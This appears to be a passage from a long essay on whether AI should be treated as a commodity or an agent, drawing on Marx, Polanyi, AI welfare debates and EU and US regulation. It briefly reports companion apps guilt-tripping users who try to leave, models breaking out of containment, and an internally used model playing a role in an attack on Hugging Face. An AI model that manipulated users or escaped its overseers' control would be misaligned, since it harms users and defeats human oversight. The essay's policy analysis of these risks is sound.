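Karl Marx thought that people in markets deal with things and prices, and lose sight of whoever did the work. A seller who can't find a human behind an AI-run company faces an extreme case of this. Marx, and later Karl Polanyi, argued that treating certain things as commodities misdescribes them. Whether selling AI also wrongs the AI, or the people who buy it, is a separate moral question. This section uses "commodity" in the broad sense of something produced for sale.

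### What machines add, according to Marx

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx tries to explain how a capitalist can buy everything at its full value, sell the product at its full value, and still make a profit. By "value" he means the labour that society normally needs to produce something, which is not the same as its price. His answer is that one commodity, labour power, creates more value when used than it costs. Labour power is a person's capacity to work, and its value is the labour needed to produce what the worker and her family live on. If six hours of labour produce a day's food, fuel and housing, and the employer gets twelve hours of work for a day's wage, the other six hours produce surplus value, the source of profit.

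Labour power comes onto the market only under two conditions. The worker must own it and sell it for limited periods, because selling it all at once would mean selling herself into slavery. She must also lack the tools and materials to make goods of her own to sell.

Marx argues that machinery "creates no new value" but passes on its own value as it wears out. A machine that costs £1,000 and lasts 1,000 days adds £1 to the value of each day's output, however useful the machine is. Apart from this wear and the fuel it burns, it works free of charge, like wind or water. Machinery can still make society much richer in useful things. If an invention lets a spinner do in six hours what used to take 36, each pound of yarn takes a sixth of the labour it did and gains only a sixth as much new value from the spinning.

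To see what this theory predicts when AI replaces workers, suppose that every company in the economy resembles a travel company with 10 human agents. Each agent works eight hours a day, adds €40 of value an hour, and earns €160 a day, the value of four hours' work. The company also uses up €800 of equipment, electricity and software a day. It then replaces eight of the agents with an AI system that costs another €800 a day. The rate of profit is s/(c + v), where s is surplus value, c is the equipment and materials used up (constant capital), and v is wages (variable capital). The figures assume that prices follow values.

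| Per day | 10 people | 2 people and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Constant capital, c | €800 | €1,600 |
| Wages, v | €1,600 | €320 |
| Surplus value, s | €1,600 | €320 |
| Value of the day's bookings | €4,000 | €2,240 |
| Rate of profit | 67% | 17% |

The first company to switch can go on charging €4,000 while its costs drop from €2,400 to €1,920, so its daily profit rises from €1,600 to €2,080. Once its rivals have switched too, competition brings the price down to €2,240 and the profit to €320. Although each company acted sensibly, together they have shrunk the total surplus by four fifths. If AI replaced the last two agents as well, there would be no surplus value.

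Two changes could offset this fall in the rate of profit. AI may make the things workers buy cheaper, so that €80 buys what €160 did and employers can pay less. AI itself may also get cheaper, perhaps by the factor of 13 that Roodman and Bye estimated for a year's progress. Either change alone would bring the rate of profit back to about 27%, and both together would raise it to 47%. But two people working eight hours add only €640 of value, so the surplus can't be larger than that even if they work for nothing. The theory firmly predicts a ceiling on total surplus value, which falls as people work fewer hours, but it doesn't predict a particular rate of profit.

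Most economists reject this theory. In standard models, owners of machines earn a return because machines are scarce and useful, and the owners could keep earning it even if nobody worked. It is hard to tell from today's profits which view is right. A chip maker with few staff and huge profits looks like a counterexample to Marx, but a Marxist can reply that it is collecting surplus value that workers produced elsewhere. The two views make clearly different predictions only for an economy with almost no human work, which doesn't exist.

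### Would a general AI count as labour power?

In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff ask whether Marx was right to reserve labour for human beings. Most of the book treats AI as a new kind of machinery. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, describes the book's central idea as AI becoming part of the economy's infrastructure, as railways did in the 19th century. A later chapter discusses artificial general intelligence.

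Marx held that human labour differs from the work of bees and machines because people imagine what they will make and can turn to almost any task. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors reply that animals are closer to people than Marx thought, and that AlphaGo has made moves that anyone would call creative in a human player. AlphaGo can only play Go, so they don't conclude that it is a worker. But an AGI that could move between unrelated tasks would have the adaptability that Marx thought special to human labour.

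According to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the book, they also think that an AGI would still be equipment if a capitalist bought it. They therefore reject the argument that work creates value, so AGIs would create value by working. To become labour power, an AGI would have to meet something like Marx's two conditions. It would need to be a legal person that sold its own capacity to work, and it would need a reason to sell, such as having to pay for electricity and computing power.

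On this view, the Lisbon booking system isn't labour power, and making it more capable wouldn't change that as long as a company owned it. This supports treating AI as a product, but only narrowly, because enslaved people did not sell labour power in Marx's sense either, yet they worked and were wronged. The agents in Zhang and Shang's simulated worlds came a little closer to Marx's conditions, since they had to earn energy to keep running, but they had no employer and nothing like self-ownership.

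Some Marxists hold that AI cannot produce surplus value because only living workers can. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift*, discussing an earlier paper by Kjøsen, takes this view and classes even sophisticated robots as dead labour, Marx's term for past work stored up in machines, but it repeats the theory without defending it.

In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, Wright (2021), a Marxist, finds such replies dogmatic. He imagines a taxi company that hides its driver in a box, then replaces him with a robot that drives the same way and costs as much as his wage. Customers notice nothing, and the company's profit stays the same. If the driver was the source of the profit, the robot seems to be the source now.

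Wright considers the usual Marxist answers and finds that none works. One is that workers can strike, but a machine breakdown also stops the profit. Another is that people build machines, but they have always used earlier machines to do so. A third is that human labour goes into every product, but it is always combined with other things.

Wright himself answers that Marx wanted to explain changes in profit, while the taxi example concerns only its level. Suppose demand for restaurant deliveries rises. Human drivers notice and start carrying meals between passengers, while the robots continue as before because nobody programmed them to look for other business. The company with human drivers then earns more. Wright concludes that people have "universal causal powers", meaning they can find ways to work harder or smarter at almost anything, whereas a machine can do only particular things.

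That contrast is less convincing than it was in 2021. An AI agent with access to a taxi company's bookings, told to find new revenue, could easily suggest delivering meals. It might not judge the opportunity well, since METR found models weakest at work that required judgement, and Claude's office shop lost money at first. But Wright expected future machines to become "hybrid capital", able to produce surplus value for a while before their limits showed, and he saw no reason in principle why the difference between human and machine labour should last. His defence of Marx therefore gets weaker as AI gets more capable.

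Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) replies that Wright has misread Marx, for whom value was a specific economic concept. Marx rejected the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power", and wrote that nature is just as much a source of useful things as labour is. On this reading, a robot that thought of delivering meals would add to society's wealth without adding value, and no new ability in AI could change that.

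This protects the theory from new AI models but makes it harder to say why labour should be the measure. Suppose that producing 100 units of electricity uses up 60, counting the electricity that goes into every input and into what the workers consume. Electricity then yields a surplus of 40, by the same kind of arithmetic that shows a surplus of labour. Wright concedes that oil or corn would serve equally well as the measure. A defender can answer that every society has to divide up people's working time, and that people, unlike electricity, care how long they work. That is a good reason to count hours of labour, but the claim that machines create no value then follows from the choice of what to count, so an economist who counts something else hasn't made a mistake about machines.

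### The people behind the machine

Marx's other argument about commodities, which doesn't depend on his theory of value, is about what he called commodity fetishism. He took the term from religious objects that worshippers believe have powers of their own. He argued that under capitalism people work for one another but meet only through the things they sell, so relations between people look like relations between things. A shopper can see that one coffee costs twice as much as another without learning anything about who picked either.

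*The AI Fetish* (2025) applies this to AI. It criticises the assumption that AI is an independent force acting on society, which is shared by people who expect AI to bring abundance and people who fear that it will take over. The article describes AI instead as stored human labour. People wrote the texts that language models learn from, and others label data and filter out harmful material. Workers in Kenya, for example, reviewed disturbing content for ChatGPT's safety systems for as little as $1.32 an hour. On this view, talk of what AI will do next makes its present owners and direction look inevitable, when people could choose differently.

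Pasquinelli's *Vectors for Workers* (2025) places AI in a longer history of automation. According to the labour theory of automation, which he traces to Adam Smith and Charles Babbage, inventors design machines by copying how people have already divided up a job. For example, the French mathematician Gaspard de Prony split the calculation of logarithmic tables among human calculators, and Babbage tried to build the method into a machine. Lohmann's *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* (2026) uses Marx's contrast between living and dead labour to explain AI companies' demand for energy, water, minerals and unpaid work.

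This is a serious objection to the agent framing. If a travel company tells a customer that its system "decided" on the airport hotel, she may not think to ask whether the hotel pays a commission. But ignoring the system's choices can also hide people's involvement. In the earlier steering example, an inspector could discover the developer's €5 payment only by recording which offers the agent picked. It would be hard to explain what the seller was paying for without saying that the agent picked offers.

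Calling AI a product can hide the people behind it, which was Marx's original complaint about commodities, just as easily as calling it an agent can. A buyer can't learn anything about the workers in Kenya from a price of $10 per million tokens. *The AI Fetish* argues that AI seems alive more because it is a commodity than because it can imitate a mind. Under either description, the remedy is to keep asking who built the system, who owns it and who gets the money.

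The article also makes the stronger claim that AI's agency is only apparent. It draws on the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, who held that thinking is entirely a social product, so that neither a brain nor a machine can think in isolation from a culture. But if people learn to think from others and are still thinkers, a model's having learned from others can't show that it doesn't think. The article adds that AI systems can't go beyond the statistical patterns of their training data or take part in making shared meanings. This is partly a claim about what AI can do, and agents that finish tasks in ways nobody had specified are some evidence against it.

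### Polanyi's fictitious commodities

In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Polanyi defined a commodity as something produced for sale. He called labour, land and money fictitious commodities because they are bought and sold but don't meet this definition. Labour is human activity, and people don't have children to supply employers. Land is another name for nature, which nobody produced. Money is a token of purchasing power that comes from banks and governments.

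The fiction matters because supply can't adjust in the usual way. Factories make fewer suitcases if the price halves, but if wages halve, there are as many people as before, and they still have to eat. Polanyi thought a society that left labour, land and money entirely to the market would destroy itself, and that people would resist before it did. He called this the double movement, in which markets spread and people push back with factory laws, trade unions and other protections.

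A commercial language model easily meets Polanyi's definition of a commodity. Developers build models to sell access to them, and would build fewer if prices fell far enough. By this definition, AI is a more genuine commodity than human labour, however much agency it has.

Some of what goes into a model is less clearly a commodity.

| Input | Did anyone produce it for sale? | Result of Polanyi's test |
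|---|---|---|
| Computer chip | Yes | Real commodity |
| Newspaper article | Usually | Real commodity |
| Free answer on a programming forum | No | Fictitious if someone sells it |
| Messages between friends | No | Fictitious if someone sells them |
| An hour of a data labeller's work | No, though she sells it | Fictitious, as labour |
| River water that cools a data centre | No | Fictitious, as land |

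Making suitcases also uses labour and nature, so the last two rows don't set AI apart. The forum answer and the messages come closer to doing so. Marshall (2026), in *On the Modern Problems of The Great Transformation*, argues that data have become a fourth fictitious commodity, because they record how people live and deal with one another, which no company created. His main example is Uber, which he says keeps about $6 of a $20 fare largely because it controls the data that connect drivers with passengers. The comparison with land is imperfect, because companies collect, store and clean data for profit before anyone can use them.

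The sociologist Bob Jessop made a similar argument about knowledge in 2007. He defined a fictitious commodity as something that has a price and a market but wasn't originally produced for profit under competitive pressure. Knowledge grows out of a common stock that a great many people contribute to, and one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. To sell it, a company first has to make it scarce through patents, copyright or secrecy. Even research that a company pays for depends on the common stock.

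A closed language model fits Jessop's description well. Its developer trains it on writing that is mostly free to read, keeps the parameters secret and charges for access. An open-weight model fits less well because its developer publishes the parameters.

If knowledge is a fictitious commodity, selling it may damage the activity it comes from. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) studied Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen by about a quarter relative to similar forums whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Many of the missing users may have got good answers from the chatbot, but in private conversations that other programmers could not learn from.

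Paying people for their writing would be fairer, but it wouldn't meet Polanyi's objection. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Many of those authors had written for sale. Paying for forum answers would extend the market to something people had been doing for other reasons.

### Would selling AI wrong the AI?

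Marx and Polanyi were concerned with what markets do to people, and neither gives a reason to think selling an AI system wrongs the system. The ability to choose among options isn't by itself a reason either. The usual reason for objecting to a sale on behalf of the thing sold is that it is a moral patient.

Even moral patienthood doesn't rule out every sale. Most people regard dogs as moral patients, and the law forbids owners to treat them cruelly but allows breeders to sell them. That status therefore limits what an owner may do, but it rules out ownership only if being owned goes against the patient's interests, as it does for a person with plans of her own. The legal scholar Gary Francione argues that animals shouldn't be property either. If an AI system had a person's interests, a company that owned it and rented it out by the hour would be more like a slaveholder than an employer,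 because the wage worker Marx describes still owns herself.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be moral patients in the near future. It describes two routes to this conclusion. The first assumes that any conscious being is a moral patient and that certain ways of processing information are enough for consciousness. One of these may be a global workspace, which makes selected information available to all parts of a system at once. On these assumptions, AI systems that come to process information in such a way will be moral patients.

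The second route is what Long, Sebo and colleagues call robust agency. It takes more than choosing among options, and might require beliefs, desires and intentions, or the ability to reflect on one's own goals. On this view, such agency could matter to whether selling a system is wrong, even if the system isn't conscious. Many philosophers doubt this, because they think nothing can go well or badly for a system that feels nothing.

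Experts dispute the premises of both routes, and Long, Sebo and colleagues claim only that the chance is too high to ignore. In earlier work, Sebo and Long suggested that even a one in a thousand chance of being conscious calls for some moral consideration. Suppose a million copies of a model are running, and there is a 0.1% chance that this kind of model can suffer. The expected number of beings that can suffer is

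0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000.

But because the copies are alike, the true number is probably either a million or zero. A critic can object that this reasoning lets very small probabilities determine policy, since running more copies always raises the expected number. Such probabilities could justify a minor precaution, but they make a weaker case for banning sales, because a ban would certainly take a useful service away from many people.

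The chance is hard to estimate because language models learn from text in which people describe their feelings, so a model's output may describe pain whether or not the model feels anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch, one of the co-authors, calls this the gaming problem. Long, Sebo and colleagues recommend that AI companies acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency, and prepare policies for treating them appropriately.

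Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind. It hired Kyle Fish, another of the co-authors, to work on AI welfare in 2024, and announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. In August 2025 it let two Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to keep the parameters of publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude has moral status, and it still sells access to Claude. Its measures work like animal welfare laws, which limit how people treat an animal without forbidding its sale. A sceptic might add that these measures also make the product sound more remarkable.

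Joanna Bryson, who opposes legal personhood for AI, thinks developers should avoid the problem at the design stage. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argued that people should build robots as tools, own them and remain responsible for them. She has since regretted the word "slaves" because of its human history. She reasoned that because people design robots, including any goals the robots have, they can choose to build robots to which they owe nothing. For example, she wrote that developers should back up a robot's memory so that nobody feels obliged to rescue the robot from a fire.

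Her advice is hard to follow if nobody knows which designs would give an AI interests. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza propose that developers avoid building systems whose moral status is unclear. But this rule might forbid more commercial systems the more seriously one takes the arguments of Long, Sebo and colleagues.

Developers might instead try to design an AI so that being owned would satisfy its interests. A booking system with feelings, for example, might enjoy finding hotels more than anything else. Steve Petersen has argued that building such a willing servant need not wrong it, because serving people gives it what it wants. Schwitzgebel and Garza object that an AI with a person's moral standing should be able to value itself accordingly, and shouldn't have a built-in tendency to put its owner first. If they are right, the booking system's enjoyment of its work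 wouldn't make it acceptable to sell.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is more worried about AI that only seems conscious. In August 2025 he warned that developers could soon build systems that remember their past, have a consistent personality and claim to have experiences. He said there was no evidence that current AI is conscious, but he expected many people to believe that these future systems were and to campaign for their rights and even citizenship. He wants developers to avoid making AI seem conscious.

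This advice can conflict with research on AI welfare. If a developer trains a model never to claim that it has feelings, fewer users will falsely believe that it does. But the training changes the model's self-reports without necessarily changing what it feels, if it feels anything. Researchers would then lose those reports as evidence, although the gaming problem already makes them poor evidence.

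### What a sale can do to the buyer

A sale can also do moral damage even when the thing sold has no interests. In *Market-Inalienability* (1987) and *Contested Commodities* (1996), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued that some things are so closely tied to who a person is that treating them as interchangeable objects with a price gives people a worse understanding of themselves and each other. She was writing mainly about the sale of sex, babies and body parts. She also worried that once a market exists, unpaid versions of the same thing may change, since even people who never sell may start to think in terms of price.

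In Radin's main examples, a human seller gives up something of herself. An AI companion has no such seller, so any damage is to its users and to what they come to expect from other people. A company that sells companionship by subscription has a reason to keep the user talking and to leave out the inconveniences of a friend, who can be busy, disagree or need help. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School reported in 2025 that popular companion apps responded to about two in five goodbyes with tactics such as making the user feel guilty about leaving.

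In earlier work, Radin distinguished property that money can replace from property that has become part of its owner's life. An insurance payment makes up for a wedding ring stolen from a jeweller, but an identical ring doesn't make up for one stolen from the woman who wore it. The people who missed GPT-4o were more like the woman than the jeweller, since even a better model didn't replace it for them. But they had never owned it, and OpenAI restored it only to withdraw it from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

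It is less clear whether AI companions replace human friends. In separate experiments, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. In a four-week trial of ChatGPT with nearly 1,000 people, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

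Radin recognised that banning a sale can also do harm, because a poor person who can't legally sell something may have no better way to earn money. A ban can similarly harm lonely people who buy AI companionship, since losing a chatbot doesn't give them a friend. For many such cases she proposed incomplete commodification, which allows the sale but keeps parts of the relationship outside the market. A company might be allowed to charge for an AI companion, for example, but not to sell declarations of love as an upgrade or use guilt to stop a customer from cancelling. Such rules protect the customer, so the case for them doesn't depend on whether the companion has feelings.

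## What does each framing imply for politics and regulation?

A ban on AI companions that use guilt to keep customers from leaving treats the companion as a product with an unfair feature. A legislator who thinks of the companion as an agent might ask whose interests it serves and require its developer to put the user's first. Either law could help the same customer, but officials who rely on one framing will overlook some problems, and their choice of framing also affects which companies the rules cover and when.

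### Five policy areas

| Policy area | Noticed under the product framing | Missed under the product framing | Noticed under the agent framing | Missed under the agent framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Defects, false claims, unfair terms | Harmful choices by a system that works as designed | Divided loyalty | Sellers who blame their software |
| Competition | Prices, market shares, cost of switching | Rival companies whose systems choose alike | Collusion and shared habits | Who owns the models and chips |
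| Jobs and tax | Investment, profits, lost payroll taxes | Systems that direct human staff | Decisions that pass from managers to AI | Who receives the income |
| Trade | Cross-border sales of chips and services | Foreign influence over decisions made at home | Dependence on a supplier that can change the agent | Limits on chips and electricity |
| Political power | Lobbying and ownership | Officials who approve whatever a system recommends | Loss of human decision-making | People who gain from that loss |

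Consumer authorities have long experience with products, and can test whether a booking system leaks card details or fine a seller that hides its fees. A booking system could pass these checks and still favour hotels that pay commission. British regulators had the same problem with financial advisers, who took commission from the companies whose investments they recommended. At the end of 2012 the regulators banned commission on new advice about retail investments, so advisers had to charge customers directly. A similar rule could cover shopping agents, although direct fees may lead some people with small savings to go without financial advice. The rule would have to specify which company owes the duty, or each company could blame the software.

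In competition policy, the two framings can give very different measurements of the same market. Suppose 10 travel companies each have 10% of the market. A standard index of concentration adds up the squares of the market shares, which gives 10 × 10² = 1,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so this one looks healthy. But suppose eight of the companies rent the same model and the other two each use a different one. Measured by model, the index is

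80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600.

If most AI booking services use the same model, hotels that it rarely selects may lose most of their bookings, even though customers have 10 companies to choose from. The problem is smaller than the shared model suggests, because each company gives the model its own instructions. A regulator would have to send the same requests to all 10 systems to find out how similar their choices are.

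For tax, treating AI as capital works fairly well. Take an employee who costs a company €40,000 a year, of which the government collects €14,000 in income tax and social contributions. The company replaces her with an AI service for €15,000 and makes €25,000 more profit, which the government taxes at 25%. If the service's seller makes €3,000 on the contract and pays the same rate in the same country, the government collects

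0.25 × (25,000 + 3,000) = €7,000,

half of what it did before. If she finds a similar job, it collects €21,000. A finance ministry can work all this out without asking whether the AI makes choices.

The agent framing might suggest taxing each AI worker, but taxing profits or computing would be more sensible. If the tax were €5,000 a year per AI worker, a company with 10 of them could save €45,000 by merging them into one. The agent framing is more useful in the workplace, where a system that a tax official would see only as a software subscription may decide who gets the Sunday shift.

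A country can depend heavily on a foreign AI supplier while paying it little. If a city in Portugal pays an American company €150,000 a year for a system that assesses benefit claims, trade statistics record a modest import of services, but not the supplier's ability to change how the system treats claimants or to withdraw it. In November 2026 the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a statement by two groups of advisers to the European Commission, recommended that Europe build its own capacity to evaluate AI and reduce such dependencies. But someone who thinks of AI only as an agent may forget that it runs on chips in data centres, and a government can restrict exports of chips more easily than it can supervise a foreign agent's decisions.

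The same benefits office shows the effect on political power. An official who decides 40 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If the city introduces AI recommendations and expects 400 decisions a day, she has 72 seconds. In practice, the system now decides most claims, but a product inspector may find nothing wrong if it is 95% accurate and an official still signs every decision. Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar point about war in Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*, a Romanian report on his interview with *The Economist*. He says people still pull the trigger, but AI increasingly selects the targets. The agent framing can in turn hide the role of the politician who set the quota of 400 and now tells claimants that the computer refused them.

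### Leicht's case against product rules

Leicht thinks product rules work best when a new technology replaces an old one. For example, a regulator can ask whether self-driving cars crash less often than human drivers, or whether e-cigarettes are healthier than cigarettes. But people want AI to do much more than replace existing products, and he argues that rules comparing its harms with those of older technology penalise it for changing things.

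Leicht argues that the knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor for children can also make it useful to a criminal, and that a developer can't easily remove one use and keep the other. Suppose a restriction would prevent €40 million of fraud a year but cost pupils and small businesses €100 million in lost help. An anti-fraud agency would count only the fraud prevented and support the restriction. Leicht expects agencies, unions and security experts each to campaign against the harms in their own field, until developers face a patchwork of overlapping rules. He already sees this in the EU's AI Act, which can apply general, risk-specific and sector-specific requirements to one system. He also fears a backlash that would remove the useful protections along with the rest.

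This part of his argument is too hard on product law. The risk-benefit test for design defects weighs a safeguard against the usefulness lost by adding it, contrary to his claim that liability takes no account of the good a system does. Drug regulators approve chemotherapy, which is poisonous, because it saves lives. Their task is easier, since the same patient usually gets both the benefit and the harm, whereas the pupil and the fraud victim are different people. His objection applies mainly to agencies responsible for one kind of harm, and a government could deal with it by having one body consider all the effects together.

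Leicht argues that autonomy breaks the causal chain between a person's decision and the harm. One of his cases is an agent that works for many people at once. For example, 30 neighbours might share an agent that buys electricity for their building. It reads all their messages and signs a three-year contract that turns out to be expensive. None of them asked for that contract, and the developer has never heard of the building. Like Dean Ball, Leicht worries that developers may not release an agent at all if they are liable for choices it makes that they can't predict.

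Third, he argues that harm can build up from products that are each acceptable on their own. His example is smartphones, which some researchers blame for worse mental health among teenagers. If they are right, the damage came from the spread of many devices and apps, and no regulator could have prevented it by inspecting the first iPhone.

Suppose 10 employers each use hiring software that wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates, and a regulator accepts that error rate. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 10 reject the same good candidate is 0.1¹⁰, or one in 10 billion. If all 10 use the same model and it makes the same errors each time, one in 10 good candidates would get no offer from any of them. Each employer's software meets the regulator's standard in both cases.

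Leicht would therefore regulate what goes into AI rather than what comes out. His list includes transparency requirements for developers, private bodies that oversee them, rules on who can get advanced models and computing power, policies to spread AI's profits, and research on keeping AI under control. He accepts that this would allow some scams, job losses and crimes that stricter rules on uses might have prevented. He thinks preventing all of them would mean preventing the technology, and that politicians have limited political support to use on AI rules.

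"Inputs" is a loose name for such a varied list, and some items on it have little to do with his objections. Making a developer publish its safety plans would not reveal the 1,000 rejected candidates. To find them, someone would have to study employers' decisions together, so his third point supports better monitoring of society at least as much as regulating developers. Rules on computing power also go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 10²⁵, and a rule with a fixed threshold would no longer cover it.

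### Do product rules keep people responsible?

Defenders of product rules can argue that Leicht gives up the rules' main advantage, which is that a person or company always answers for the harm. If courts and regulators start from the agent's choices, companies can blame the agent, as Air Canada tried to do when it denied responsibility for its chatbot's advice.

The defence deals well with some broken causal chains. Under strict liability, a court doesn't need to know which neighbour's message led to a bad result, only whether the agent was defective and who supplied it. Reconstructing an agent's reasons gets harder as agents become more autonomous, so a rule that doesn't require it becomes more valuable.

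But the defence fails if the product has no defect. The electricity agent may have made a reasonable bet on future prices, and all 10 employers used software that met the official standard. Product rules then leave nobody responsible, although people have lost money or jobs. The rules also fail if nobody supplied the system to anyone.

Leicht doesn't propose blaming AI, either. A law that requires a developer to assess risks and report accidents makes a company responsible just as firmly as a product rule does. So the defence is a good argument against letting companies blame their software, but not for preferring rules on products to rules on developers. The need to compensate injured users is a reason to prefer product rules, because a fine on a developer pays those users nothing. Governments can use both kinds of rule, and the EU does so within a single law.

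### From toys to language models

The EU modelled much of the AI Act on its safety rules for goods such as toys and lifts. Under those rules, a manufacturer must check that its product meets legal requirements, keep documents to prove it and add a CE mark before selling the product. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have to follow a similar process. The Act also applies directly to AI used as a safety component in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the duties for AI in these products start on 2 August 2028, and those for a separate list of high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027.

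The European Commission's *AI Act* page explains that the rules depend on how AI is used. They ban nine practices, including social scoring and harmful manipulation. Software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan counts as high-risk. The Lisbon booking system is probably neither banned nor high-risk, so the travel company mainly has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. A recruitment tool built on the same model would face much stricter rules.

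That approach doesn't work for the model itself, because nobody knows in advance all the ways people will use it. The Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which regulators judge by their power instead of their use. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft, and one of these models to a jet engine that could power many different aircraft.

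Developers can show that they comply with the rules on models by following a voluntary code of practice, part of which covers how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities for serious risks (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. If one executive owns the risk that agents escape from a test and another person checks her work, a regulator knows whom to question if agents do escape. Leicht criticises the law behind the code for treating AI as a product, but this arrangement is close to what he wants.

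### State laws on developers

Some American states have written laws that apply mainly to developers. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed one, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that it covers anyone who trains a "frontier" model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties. Only a handful of models pass the computing threshold now, but analysts expect about 30 in 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

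LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) says a large developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, update it each year, report serious safety incidents, and hire independent auditors annually. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits required from 2028. Similar laws in California and New York don't require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

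New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that it gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules. Large developers will have to register with the regulator and report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days for such reports.

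These laws apply equally whether a model books flights or sorts job applications, so they avoid the patchwork that Leicht dislikes. They also don't cover most everyday harm. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A shopping agent that costs 10 million users €15 each causes €150 million in damage, far below that threshold.

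### Models that never go on sale

A developer might finish a powerful model in January, use it to write code and run experiments, and start selling a smaller version in September. If the developer's legal duties begin with a sale, it has none for the first eight months, and those that begin in September cover only the smaller model. During those eight months, no customers or outside researchers can report problems with the powerful model, because only the developer is using it.

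Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace this gap to three assumptions behind product rules: that a company finishes developing a product before using it, that harm comes from outside users, and that duties should begin when the product reaches the market. None of these assumptions holds for a model that helps build its successor. A company may also run such a model with fewer safeguards than it would use for customers, and let it change the company's own code or start training runs.

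In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points to a real case of the danger. According to OpenAI's report, a research model that the company used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face.

Whether the AI Act covers models used only inside the company that built them depends on how one reads it. Its rules apply when a provider puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, finds four textual arguments that internal use counts. The Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up work on a commercial model doesn't qualify. The rules on general-purpose models are less clear, because they refer only to placing a model on the market. Under the Act's preamble,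 a model counts as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which partly fills this gap.

Even on the broad reading, regulators learn less about an internal model than about a released one. Kwon and Casper note that the code of practice requires a detailed report on a model only when its developer places it on the market. For an internal model, the main document is a general description of the company's safety procedures. The EU's AI Office can ask for more. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reported in November 2026 that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken out of containment. Jahangir describes a dispute over whether such powers are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, says the Act can deal with autonomous agents,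 while scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models for internal use.

The American state laws address internal use directly. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says large developers must send the regulator a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California has a similar rule. But Kwon and Casper find that both laws let the developer decide which changes to a model are big enough to disclose. Suppose a developer reports only single changes that raise a model's test score by at least 5%, and the score rises by 0.2% a day. After 90 days the score is about 20% higher (1.002⁹⁰ ≈ 1.2), but no single change was large enough to report. The regulator still gets the quarterly summary but has no independent way to check it. Illinois's auditors could help with such checks from 2028.

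The revenue test leaves another gap because it again makes reporting depend on sales, even in a law about developers. New York originally defined large developers by the computing power they used, but the amendments replaced this with revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A company that raised $5 billion from investors, trained a powerful model and sold nothing would have no revenue, so it could avoid the duty to report on internal use. California counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which would cover a subsidiary of a large firm but not an independent start-up.

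Product regulation can start before a sale. A drug company has to show regulators its plans before it tests a new medicine on people, years before it can sell any. Lawmakers could treat AI as a product and still require developers to report a model once it reaches a certain level of ability or gains access to important systems. They would need a way to find out when a model had reached that point, such as inspectors inside the company.

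### AI as normal technology

How strict such rules should be depends on what people expect AI to become. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners got little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will take similarly long to adapt to AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

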